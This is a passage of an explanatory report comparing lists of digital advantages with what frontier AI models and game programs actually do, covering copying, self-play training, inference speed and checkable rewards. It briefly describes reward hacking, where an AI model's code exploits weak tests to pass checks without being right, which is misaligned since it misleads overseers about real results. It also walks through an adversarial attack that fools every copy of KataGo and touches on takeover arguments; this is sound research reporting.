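# Digital advantages of current frontier AI models: which exist and which are missing

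## The lists of digital advantages, and how to test a model against them

A digital advantage is a way in which a mind running on computers could outperform a human because it is digital. Exact copying is the usual example. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and training before doing skilled work, whereas a second copy of a computer program needs only a machine to run on. Writers on advanced AI began listing such advantages when these minds were still hypothetical. Anyone can now compare the lists with what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given date, do in practice. Each advantage has to be checked separately, because a model can have one in full and lack another on the same list.

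### How a frontier model works

A frontier model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network works on tokens, units of text that average a little shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token.

Training sets the model's weights. During pretraining, a program feeds the network text from a vast collection, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes what developers have since added, including further training after pretraining. Lately this involves a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks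 and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers also let the model spend more computation on an answer and connect it to search engines and other tools.

Once a developer deploys a model, its weights normally stay fixed. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Each running copy with its own conversation or task is an instance. An instance can take into account only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Material in that window, such as a few worked examples, can improve the model's performance at a task without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Continual learning is stricter because it requires lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences after initial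 training, without losing earlier skills.

An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a terminal or a browser. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, notes and instructions and runs the loop. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a very small harness with two tools, a keyword search and a reader that opened one document in full. The model searched, received a page of results, then opened a document or searched again, until it answered or reached its limit of 3 to 12 tool calls, depending on the experiment. Xiao and Yu attribute their results to the model and this interface together, which is sensible for any agent because the same model may perform differently in another harness.

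On longer jobs, the working history outgrows the context window. The harness can then replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction, so that the agent can continue. The usual measure of how long a job an agent can manage is its time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

### Three lists

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) discussed two kinds of digital mind: artificial general intelligences and uploads, which are human minds moved into software. He defined an advantage as anything that helps such a mind accumulate more "optimization power" than humans have. He used that term for the general ability to achieve goals, including the mind's allies and resources.

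Sotala counts as a hardware advantage any processing power or memory beyond the minimum a digital mind would need to roughly match a human brain. Faster serial processing would let the mind think more thoughts in the same time, and a mind 10% faster than an equally skilled rival would gain more than a month over a year. Extra parallel processing would act more like a larger working memory. The self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules for particular subjects, and control over motivation, so that boredom and fatigue no longer interrupt the work. Sotala showed how much algorithms can matter by citing a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, about 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from algorithms. The co-operative advantages are copying, perfect co-operation among minds with identical goals, faster and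 less ambiguous communication, and the transfer of single skills from one mind to another. The last group, "human handicaps", covers errors of reasoning that a digital mind might avoid.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten digital advantages, five in hardware and five in software. The list is available in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom writes that neurons operate at a peak of about 200 cycles a second, compared with about 2 billion for microprocessors, and that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, compared with the speed of light for optical links. Slow signals also limit how large a brain can grow while still working as a single unit. Human working memory holds some four or five chunks of information. The most concrete software entry is memory sharing. A billion copies of a program could periodically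 synchronise their databases, giving every copy what any of them had learned in the previous hour.

Genewein and colleagues published their table of six advantages in June 2026, when language models were already in wide use, so they could give existing examples of some entries. They note that current models take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. They chose properties that grow with more computing power in ways that a biological brain cannot match, which probably explains why co-operation and motivation have no rows of their own.

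| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Greater serial speed | Faster elements; faster internal signals | Internal processing speed |
| Size | Greater parallel power | More computing elements | More parallel computation, under processing speed |
| Memory | More memory, alongside parallel power | Storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
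| Input and output | Faster listening and reading, under communication | Millions of added sensors | Input and output speed |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication, memory state included |
| Shared knowledge | Superior communication; transfer of skills | Memory sharing | Sharing of experiences, down to the raw learning signal |
| Co-operation | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | No entry |
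| Redesign | Better algorithms; new mental modules | Editability; new modules, senses and algorithms | Outside the table, as a route to superintelligence |
| Stamina | Control over boredom and fatigue | Reliability and lifespan | No entry |
| Moving between machines | Hardware upgrades | No separate entry | Substrate independence, perhaps while running |
| Freedom from human bias | Human handicaps | No entry | No entry |

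The lists agree most on speed, memory, copying and shared knowledge. Sotala also lists bias, and Bostrom adds the speed of signals inside the mind and the reliability of its parts. Only the DeepMind table has a separate entry for moving a mind from one computer to another, and its entry on shared learning is the most technical. Training computes a correction to the weights, and identical instances could share and average their corrections without having to describe in words what they had learned. The entry also includes a warning that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make one's own.

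### What the digital form permits and what a model has

An entry on these lists is a claim about what the digital form makes possible, and several further conditions have to hold before a particular model benefits. Sotala named two: hardware has to keep improving, and minds have to be easy enough to understand and modify. Nearly all his advantages outside hardware and copying depend on the second condition, which language models only partly meet. A model's weights are numbers in a file, so a developer can change any of them in an instant, but it is harder to know which ones to change to make the model a better planner.

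Bostrom observed that machine minds need a standard format to transfer memories directly, so two unrelated minds could not simply swap what they know. Copies of one model do share a format, but their weights are fixed after deployment. An instance's work therefore doesn't change its weights, and they contain nothing new to pass on to the other copies.

Amdahl's law, which Sotala took from computer science, limits how much parallel work can speed up a job. If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). When nine tenths of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can reach a factor of ten, because the remaining tenth must run in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand copies of a model working on one project. But Sotala added that the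 part that can run in parallel usually grows with the size of the problem, so extra processors may make it possible to solve a larger problem in the same time even where they cannot speed up a small one.

Copying therefore gives a model more workers, and what they achieve together depends on how well they divide the labour. Sotala noted that copying might harm the copies. If a mind that can earn a wage copies itself until the wage barely covers its hardware, each copy ends up poor, and uploaded minds that co-operate no better than people do today could not make use of their combined wealth. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in groups of present AI agents is often superficial, in that the same general model is just given different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

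The philosopher John Danaher, discussing Sotala's article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asked what such a list would establish if every entry were true. He used the term "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans, and he identified two larger arguments that rest on it. One is the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines better than people at designing machines build still better ones. The other is an argument that AI would probably bring doom: an entity vastly more powerful than humanity, with goals opposed to humanity's, would probably bring doom, and an AI beyond human level would probably be that powerful and would probably have such goals. In the second argument, the thesis supports only the premise about power.

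Danaher found Sotala's case for the thesis reasonably strong, but he thought the step from the thesis to either conclusion was sketchy because the advantages would also have to be of the right kind. Reading speed, for instance, is a large advantage that does not by itself make a model good at designing models. He was most doubtful about perfect co-operation, remarking that even ant colonies co-operate imperfectly. In his view, whether machines would co-operate like a hive depends on their algorithms, and self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine.

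### Present, partial and missing

This report gives each digital advantage one of three verdicts for frontier models. An advantage is present if it works in deployed general models and improves their results, partial if it works only in some conditions or with human help, and missing if nobody has shown it in any deployed general model. Programs that play a single game and laboratory demonstrations therefore don't count. Each verdict needs a date because several weaknesses that researchers reported in 2024 and 2025 have since narrowed.

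Exact copying of weights is an easy case to judge, and the advantage is present as of late 2026. The weights are a file, which a computer can duplicate without error. A provider can load that file onto many machines and serve many users at once with the same skills, without training each instance separately. A provider can also copy the text in an instance's context window, so that a new instance starts from the same point in a task. The two copies may still write different answers, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. This verdict covers the copying and the added volume of work, but not whether ten copies solve a hard problem better than one.

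### Disadvantages of digital minds

The DeepMind report also describes some advantages of biology. The brain uses analog computation, which could in principle need less energy than digital computation, and a digital mind has to convert signals between analog and digital whenever it deals with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument from Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that the limited bandwidth of human communication has been good for human thought.

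In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) defined the embodiment factor of an intelligence as its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. For a desktop computer, he assumed about 10 billion operations a second and a link of about 1 billion bits a second, which gives a factor of about 10. For a human, he used the computing power needed to simulate a brain, perhaps 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a speaking or reading rate of roughly 100 bits a second. This gives a factor of about 10¹⁶, which means people can communicate only a tiny fraction of what they compute.

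Lawrence reasoned that people lack the bandwidth to consult one common model of the world, so each person has to keep a private one, which includes other people and their intentions, and has to choose carefully what to say. He illustrated this with a scene a playwright had described to him. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has died, silent on the sofa, and he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she understands that he knows. The sound carries hardly any information in the engineer's sense, but she can interpret it because of what each has already worked out about the other. A machine that can transmit nearly everything it computes doesn't need to compress its messages in this way, and it may never form comparable abstractions.

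Lawrence gave his figures as rough orders of magnitude, and the one for machines does not describe a language model. A model that communicates in text does a lot of arithmetic for every token it writes, so its ratio would be far above 10. Genewein and colleagues reply more directly that training on human text seems to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree. But they doubt that borrowed abstractions are enough. They think a present-day model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or universal gravitation to build on. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and treat it as an open hypothesis. They add that large groups of models might still exceed human ability even if no single model could.

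### Human handicaps

Sotala thought that an artificial general intelligence might never have human biases. Language models make this less likely than it seemed in 2012, because they learn from human-written text. Xiao and Yu tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for something like anchoring, the human tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. They invented small fictional worlds with known answers. The first page of search results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The researchers changed only the order of the two non-neutral documents.

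Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document was on top, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Too many of the tenth model's responses were missing to tell whether it was affected. Opus 5's errors came from not opening the right document. When it did open that document, in 58 of these trials, it never gave the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in nearly every trial and still gave the wrong answer in about two thirds of them. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt in full, so that the models didn't have to search, they detected an order effect in only one of the ten, though that task differed from the search task in other ways too. They didn't test people, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better.

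This evidence suggests that models are only partly free of human bias as of late 2026, and that this freedom is less clearly an advantage than speed or copying. In the invented worlds, one answer was right and the order of the documents was irrelevant. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that many real decisions lack such a clear standard for judging answers. A physician may describe a treatment by its survival rate or its death rate depending on the available alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up useful information.

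## Game-playing programs, where the advantages came first

Programs that play games had several of the listed advantages years before general models did. The best-known case is Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Programmers built strong chess programs around rules of thumb from human experts. Nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, so Go programs had to get their knowledge from machine learning.

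AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go world champion in 2016, first learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned entirely by playing against itself (self-play). A more general version, AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the same way.

### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, paired a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and one number estimating the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Its weights start at random values, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats a loop:

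1. The program plays a full game against itself.
2. Before each move it searches ahead by running 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves that the network rates as likely or that led to good positions earlier, along with moves that the search has seldom tried. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new set of move probabilities, and the program picks its move from these.
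3. When the game ends, the rules give the result. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its estimate for each position comes closer to the actual result.
4. The adjusted network replaces the old one and plays both sides in the next games.

For one position, training reduces the quantity (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖². The first term measures the error in v, the network's estimate of the game's result z. The second term is smallest when pₐ, the network's probability for each move a, matches πₐ, the probability that the search gave it. The last term discourages very large weights θ, and c sets how strongly. This loop of search and training works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to produce in one step what previously took 800 simulations, and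 the next search starts from the improved network.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the best earlier one in generating training games only if it won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

Silver and his team used 5,000 specialised chips to play AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train its network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many as AlphaZero did. After 4 hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against it and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its speed advantage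 was therefore in gathering experience, which let it search far more selectively during a match.

### OpenAI Five

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a game lasts around 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, hides much of the map from each team, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to play Dota 2, which makes about 20,000 decisions in a row each game. Five copies of one network each controlled one of the team's characters, called heroes. The program played four fifths of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

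The training system took in about 2 million frames of play every 2 seconds. The program acts every 0.133 seconds of game time, so if each frame is one of those moments, the system took in roughly 360 years of play a day. Each game ran at half its normal speed, because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. At half speed, producing a million frames a second requires around 270,000 games in parallel.

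In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The wins include 3,140 games that human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. All these games used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units. People had also written fixed rules for some of the program's choices, such as the order in which its heroes bought items.

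### AlphaStar, and whether it won by speed

In StarCraft II, players build up an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games. This training alone placed it above 84% of ranked players.

Plain self-play in this game can cycle through strategies without improving, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. The researchers therefore trained a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained to beat all the others. Three more trained only to exploit weaknesses in the main agents, and six trained to exploit weaknesses in the whole league. Each agent trained on 32 chips for 44 days, and the researchers saved almost 900 versions as opponents. Playing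 online under anonymous accounts, the final main agents reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players.

An earlier version had beaten professionals ten games to one, and those matches started an argument. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the games columnist Young admired the program but objected to DeepMind's claim that it played with human-like limits on speed and perception. Aleksi Pietikäinen had analysed the games in detail and, according to a summary in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, found that AlphaStar made more than 1,000 actions a minute for five-second stretches and exceeded 1,500 for fractions of a second. Scientific American reported that professionals make more than 300 a minute.

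Pietikäinen suspected that the human recordings were the cause. As Boing Boing relayed his argument, people click needlessly out of habit, AlphaStar copied the habit, and DeepMind had to loosen the speed limit to allow for these clicks. The program could then use the extra actions for bursts of superhuman control in battle. Needless clicks give no advantage, so the objection depends on how many of the actions in those bursts had an effect.

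DeepMind tightened the conditions for the final version of AlphaStar, which had to view the map through a movable camera, as people do. It was also limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, according to Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II with 99.8% efficiency*. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that raising the limit made the program weaker. They suggest that it then spent its training refining small manoeuvres and learned fewer strategies. This is fairly good evidence that the later AlphaStar didn't need extra clicks, but it doesn't show whether the same was true in the earlier matches, which a different version played under looser limits. The cap also didn't limit precision. As a reader's comment in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out, the program places every command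 exactly, while a person has to hit a small target with a mouse.

### What these programs had and lacked

| Advantage | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel copies | Yes | Yes, also as teammates | Yes |
| Pooled learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, within each agent |
| Improvement without human examples | Yes | Yes, but with hand-made rewards | No |
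| Breadth | One trained network per game | One game | One agent per race |
| Learning during a match | No | No | No |
| Choice of its own tasks | No | No | No |

OpenAI Five pooled its learning in a way that matches the DeepMind table's entry on sharing the raw learning signal. Up to 1,536 graphics processors each computed a correction to the weights from different stretches of play, and the system averaged the corrections before applying them. Training slowed considerably when the data came from weights a few minutes out of date, and using the same data two or three times could halve the speed. Early in training, the system reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast with batches eight times as large.

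OpenAI's engineers also edited the program as they went. More than twenty times, they changed the network or the game and carried the existing skill over into the new version instead of starting again. But the edits left the program weaker than a fresh network, which trained for two months on the final set-up and won over 98% of its games against the original.

AlphaZero's training method worked for several games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each one, so the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. The weights of AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar all stayed fixed during a match. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could carry information through a game in the network's internal memory, but they learned nothing from a defeat that they could use in the next game. People chose the game, the opponents and the definition of success.

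### Simulators, scores and retries

All this depended on unusually convenient conditions. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game in software, so it could calculate the result of any move without playing it on a real board. The rules also determined the result of every finished game, and losing millions of games used only electricity and computer time. Under these conditions, a developer can give a program more experience by adding computers, without needing a person to judge any of it.

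The conditions are weaker in the harder video games. In Dota 2, the result comes after about 20,000 decisions, so it is unclear which of them mattered. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues report that these were important for successful training. In StarCraft II, a beginner is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of steps needed to build an air force and use it well, so AlphaStar learned such sequences from recordings of human games. In a reduced test without human data, it reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method.

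Berner's team hypothesised that their approach could solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest could run in parallel, but few jobs outside games meet that condition.

### A flaw in every copy

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program, and it learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They had this attacker play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

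The successful attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, though the attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. At 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

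All copies of a KataGo network have the same weights, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. A Go expert on the team learned this trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Other players made it work against several separately trained Go programs, so a second program is not necessarily an independent check on the first. KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone exploited the flaw. OpenAI Five's public record therefore calls for caution too, because casual opponents may never find a flaw that a dedicated attacker would.

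In December 2022, KataGo's developers added to its training a small share of self-play games that started with the attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more thorough defences.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
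|---|---|---|
| A year of KataGo's own training on attack positions | 91%, with a new kind of attack | 512 |
| The same, five months later | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81%, from a newly trained attacker | 512 |
| The same | 42%, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Defending against a known attack was easy, but none of the defences stopped newly trained attackers. They did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

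Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play was the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never see the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which is close to what AlphaStar's league did. It is unclear whether the league protected AlphaStar better, because its online matches were anonymous and nobody could study it and return with a counter-strategy.

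### From games to mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, software can judge a language model's answers much as a referee judges a board game, by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these automatic checks as the score. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The training program draws a question, the model writes several answers, and a checker scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely.

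*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version in which training maximises the average score minus a penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref). The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of a reference copy, π_ref, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty helps the model keep the abilities it already had.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, discusses group relative policy optimization, a popular method from 2024 that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used it in DeepSeekMath and then in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which it described in a 2025 paper.

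By August 2026, *UI-Mate* (2026) was applying the approach to agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Each task needs a fixed starting state and a checker that returns 0 in that state and 1 once the task is complete. Because such tasks take a lot of work to write by hand, *UI-Mate* generates them automatically, then tests whether each checker matches its instruction.

Like AlphaZero's training, the loop scores attempts automatically and makes retries easy. But a language model starts from human text, much as AlphaStar started from human games, and its usual training has no opponent that improves at the same pace, so developers have to keep supplying questions of suitable difficulty. If all the model's answers to a question are wrong, training has no success to reinforce. The survey identifies finding rare successes as the method's main difficulty.

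### Where checkable scores run out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents RLVR as a way to avoid the errors of a learned reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. It describes the remaining danger as an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that exploits weak tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats that danger as much more widespread and grades tasks by the gap between the check and the real goal. The gap is small for mathematics with a known answer and medium for search questions, where the score measures overlap with a reference answer and can reward the wrong passage. It is large for search behaviour and for badly designed web tasks. Checkers also reject some correct answers, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) covers research on this error.

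Many valuable tasks have no such check. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. The statistical survey concludes that verifiable rewards capture only a narrow notion of quality and that human feedback remains necessary for subjective tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) belongs to a line of work that scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics cover more kinds of work, but another model usually has to apply them, so the score again depends on fallible judgement.

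As of late 2026, frontier models therefore have only a partial ability to improve through automatically scored practice. Such practice works where a check that is easy to run comes close to measuring the real goal, and it normally stops at deployment. Choosing a direction for AI research is much harder to practice this way, because the result may take months to arrive and nobody can rerun those months a million times to see which choice was best.

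## Speed of reading, thinking and writing

AlphaZero's speed mattered mainly in training, whereas deployed language models use their speed to read, reason and write. These models read much faster than they write, because chips can process all the tokens of a prompt together but have to produce an answer one token at a time. They do both far faster than people, though this doesn't speed up a whole job by as much.

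### Prefill and decoding

Engineers call the reading stage prefill. The whole prompt exists before the model starts, so the chips can process all its tokens together, layer by layer. In each layer, the calculation for each token uses the previous layer's results for earlier tokens, which are ready by then. The software keeps some of these results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid repeating the work later.

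The writing stage is called decoding. Each token's probabilities depend on the tokens already picked, so each step cannot begin until the previous one has finished. A thousand-token answer normally takes a thousand steps in a row.

The chip does about two operations per token with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, but it first has to fetch the weight from memory. In prefill, it can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. When the model writes for a single user, the chip has to fetch the weight again for every token.

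The difference shows up in prices. Mistral, a French developer, charges $0.70 per million input tokens for Mistral Large 4 and $2.10 per million output tokens. Cached input costs $0.07 per million tokens. Prices depend on more than computing costs, but this pattern is what one would expect from the two stages.

### The memory limit

Fetching the weights sets an upper limit on decoding speed for a single user:

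tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weights × bytes per weight)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second. A model's active weights are the ones it uses for a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token.

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because its size is public, while developers of the leading closed models rarely reveal theirs. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on the developer's model card, the model uses four of its 128 experts plus one shared expert at each step, so about 52 billion of its roughly one trillion weights are active. NVIDIA (2026) lists a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second for a server with eight B200 chips, or 8 terabytes a second per chip. At one byte per weight, each token requires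 reading 52 gigabytes, so one chip could write at most 8,000 ÷ 52, or about 154, tokens a second.

The arithmetic takes far less time than fetching the weights. Based on NVIDIA's figures, a B200 can do about 4.5 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, so the 104 billion operations behind one token take about 0.02 milliseconds. Fetching the weights takes 6.5 milliseconds, about 280 times as long. Faster memory therefore helps a single user more than faster arithmetic. NVIDIA's preliminary figure for the memory bandwidth of its newer Rubin chip is 22 terabytes a second, which would raise the limit to about 423 tokens a second. Storing each weight in half a byte would double the limit on either chip, but the lower precision can make the model less accurate.

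### Splitting, batching and guessing ahead

The one-chip calculation is a simplification, because Mistral Large 4 takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight and a B200 holds only 180 gigabytes. All the examples on the model card use eight chips. Each chip can hold a slice of the weights and read it at the same time as the others, so their bandwidths add up. Eight B200s could in principle write about 1,230 tokens a second for one user. In practice they would be slower, because they have to exchange partial results many times per token. *Hardware Overview*, a guide from the cloud provider Vultr, gives the link between any two B200s in a server as 1.8 terabytes a second and treats these links as critical for splitting a model.

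Providers rarely devote a whole server to one user. Instead, they batch many conversations together, so the chips fetch a weight once and apply it to the next token of each conversation. Batching adds little time to each step in a model that uses all its weights for every token, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. But in a mixture of experts, different conversations need different experts. If the choices were spread evenly, a batch of 128 users would use nearly all the experts in Mistral Large 4, and the chips would have to fetch almost the full terabyte of weights at every step.

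| Set-up for Mistral Large 4 | Combined bandwidth | Data per step | Upper limit for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, one user | 64 TB/s | 52 GB | 1,230 tokens/s |
| Eight B200s, 128 users | 64 TB/s | about 1,000 GB | 64 tokens/s |
| Eight Rubins, one user | 176 TB/s | 52 GB | 3,380 tokens/s |
| Eight Rubins, 128 users | 176 TB/s | about 1,000 GB | 176 tokens/s |

With 128 users, the B200 server could write about 8,200 tokens a second in total, nearly seven times as many as with one user, but each user would get only about a nineteenth of the single-user speed. A provider can therefore sell the same model as a cheap slow service or an expensive fast one. These limits also leave out the KV cache, which the chips have to read for each user at every step, so long conversations slow decoding further. Some providers run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips and move each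 cache from the prefill group to the decoding group.

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the small model makes k guesses and each has an independent probability a of being accepted, a pass yields (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a) tokens on average. Four guesses with an 80% chance each give about 3.4 tokens per pass. The gain is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model because the guessed tokens may need different experts, so the chips have to fetch more weights.

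Some chip makers have built specialised inference chips that keep weights in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster but holds much less, so a large model needs many chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 500 words a second each, mostly on specialised chips. That is around 670 tokens a second, which is below the single-user limit for Mistral Large 4 on eight B200s, so the speed alone is plausible for a model of that size. Running a million copies at that speed is harder because large batches slow every copy down, and a superintelligent model might have far more active weights.

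### Comparison with people

Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 50. A common rule of thumb is that a token is three quarters of a word, so 100,000 tokens come to about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. A person would need a little over five hours to read it.

Mistral Large 4 would need about 10 quadrillion operations for the same text. Eight B200s could do these in 0.3 seconds at full speed, or in 0.7 seconds at 40% of full speed, the share Dean assumes. This leaves out the work of relating the tokens to one another, which grows faster than the length of the text. But even if prefill took ten times as long, the model would read about 2,600 times as fast as the person. This compares only the speed of taking in the text, and a model may still overlook a detail that a careful reader would notice.

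The advantage in writing is smaller. At 64 tokens a second, the limit for a busy server, the model produces about 2,900 words a minute, which is 58 times typing speed and 19 times the speed of speech.

Reasoning models reduce this advantage further because they write long reasoning before the answer, and users often see only a summary of it or none of it. Suppose a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,000-token answer. At 64 tokens a second, the whole response takes about 156 seconds. The user gets 750 words, or fewer than 300 a minute, which is only slightly faster than a person reads. But a person answering the same question would also have to think first, and typing 750 words would alone take 15 minutes. Developers give users some choice between speed and quality. Mistral, for example, offers three reasoning modes for its model.

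Thinking speed is harder to compare. Dean's forecast equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words a second, four times as fast as they speak. But much human thought doesn't take the form of words, and a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion, so token counts are a poor guide to who would solve a problem sooner. As of late 2026, frontier models read and write faster than people, but their advantage in thinking speed depends on the problem and on how much reasoning it takes.

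### Why fast writing is not equally fast work

Amdahl's law applies to parallel processors and to any other job in which only one part gets faster. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, eight of which go to reading, thinking and writing. A model that works 50 times as fast does that part in just under ten minutes. The other two hours stay the same, so the whole job takes about 2 hours and 10 minutes, a speed-up of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/50), or about 4.6 times. Making the model ten times faster again would save less than nine more minutes. No model could make the job more than five times as fast without shortening the other two hours.

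In software, those two hours might go to running tests, waiting for a colleague's approval or finding out what a customer wants. Time horizons, which count human time, do not capture these delays. Some large jobs have still become very fast. Genewein and colleagues cite the port of Bun, a 500,000-line program, to another programming language in under two weeks.

### A company that set out to double its output

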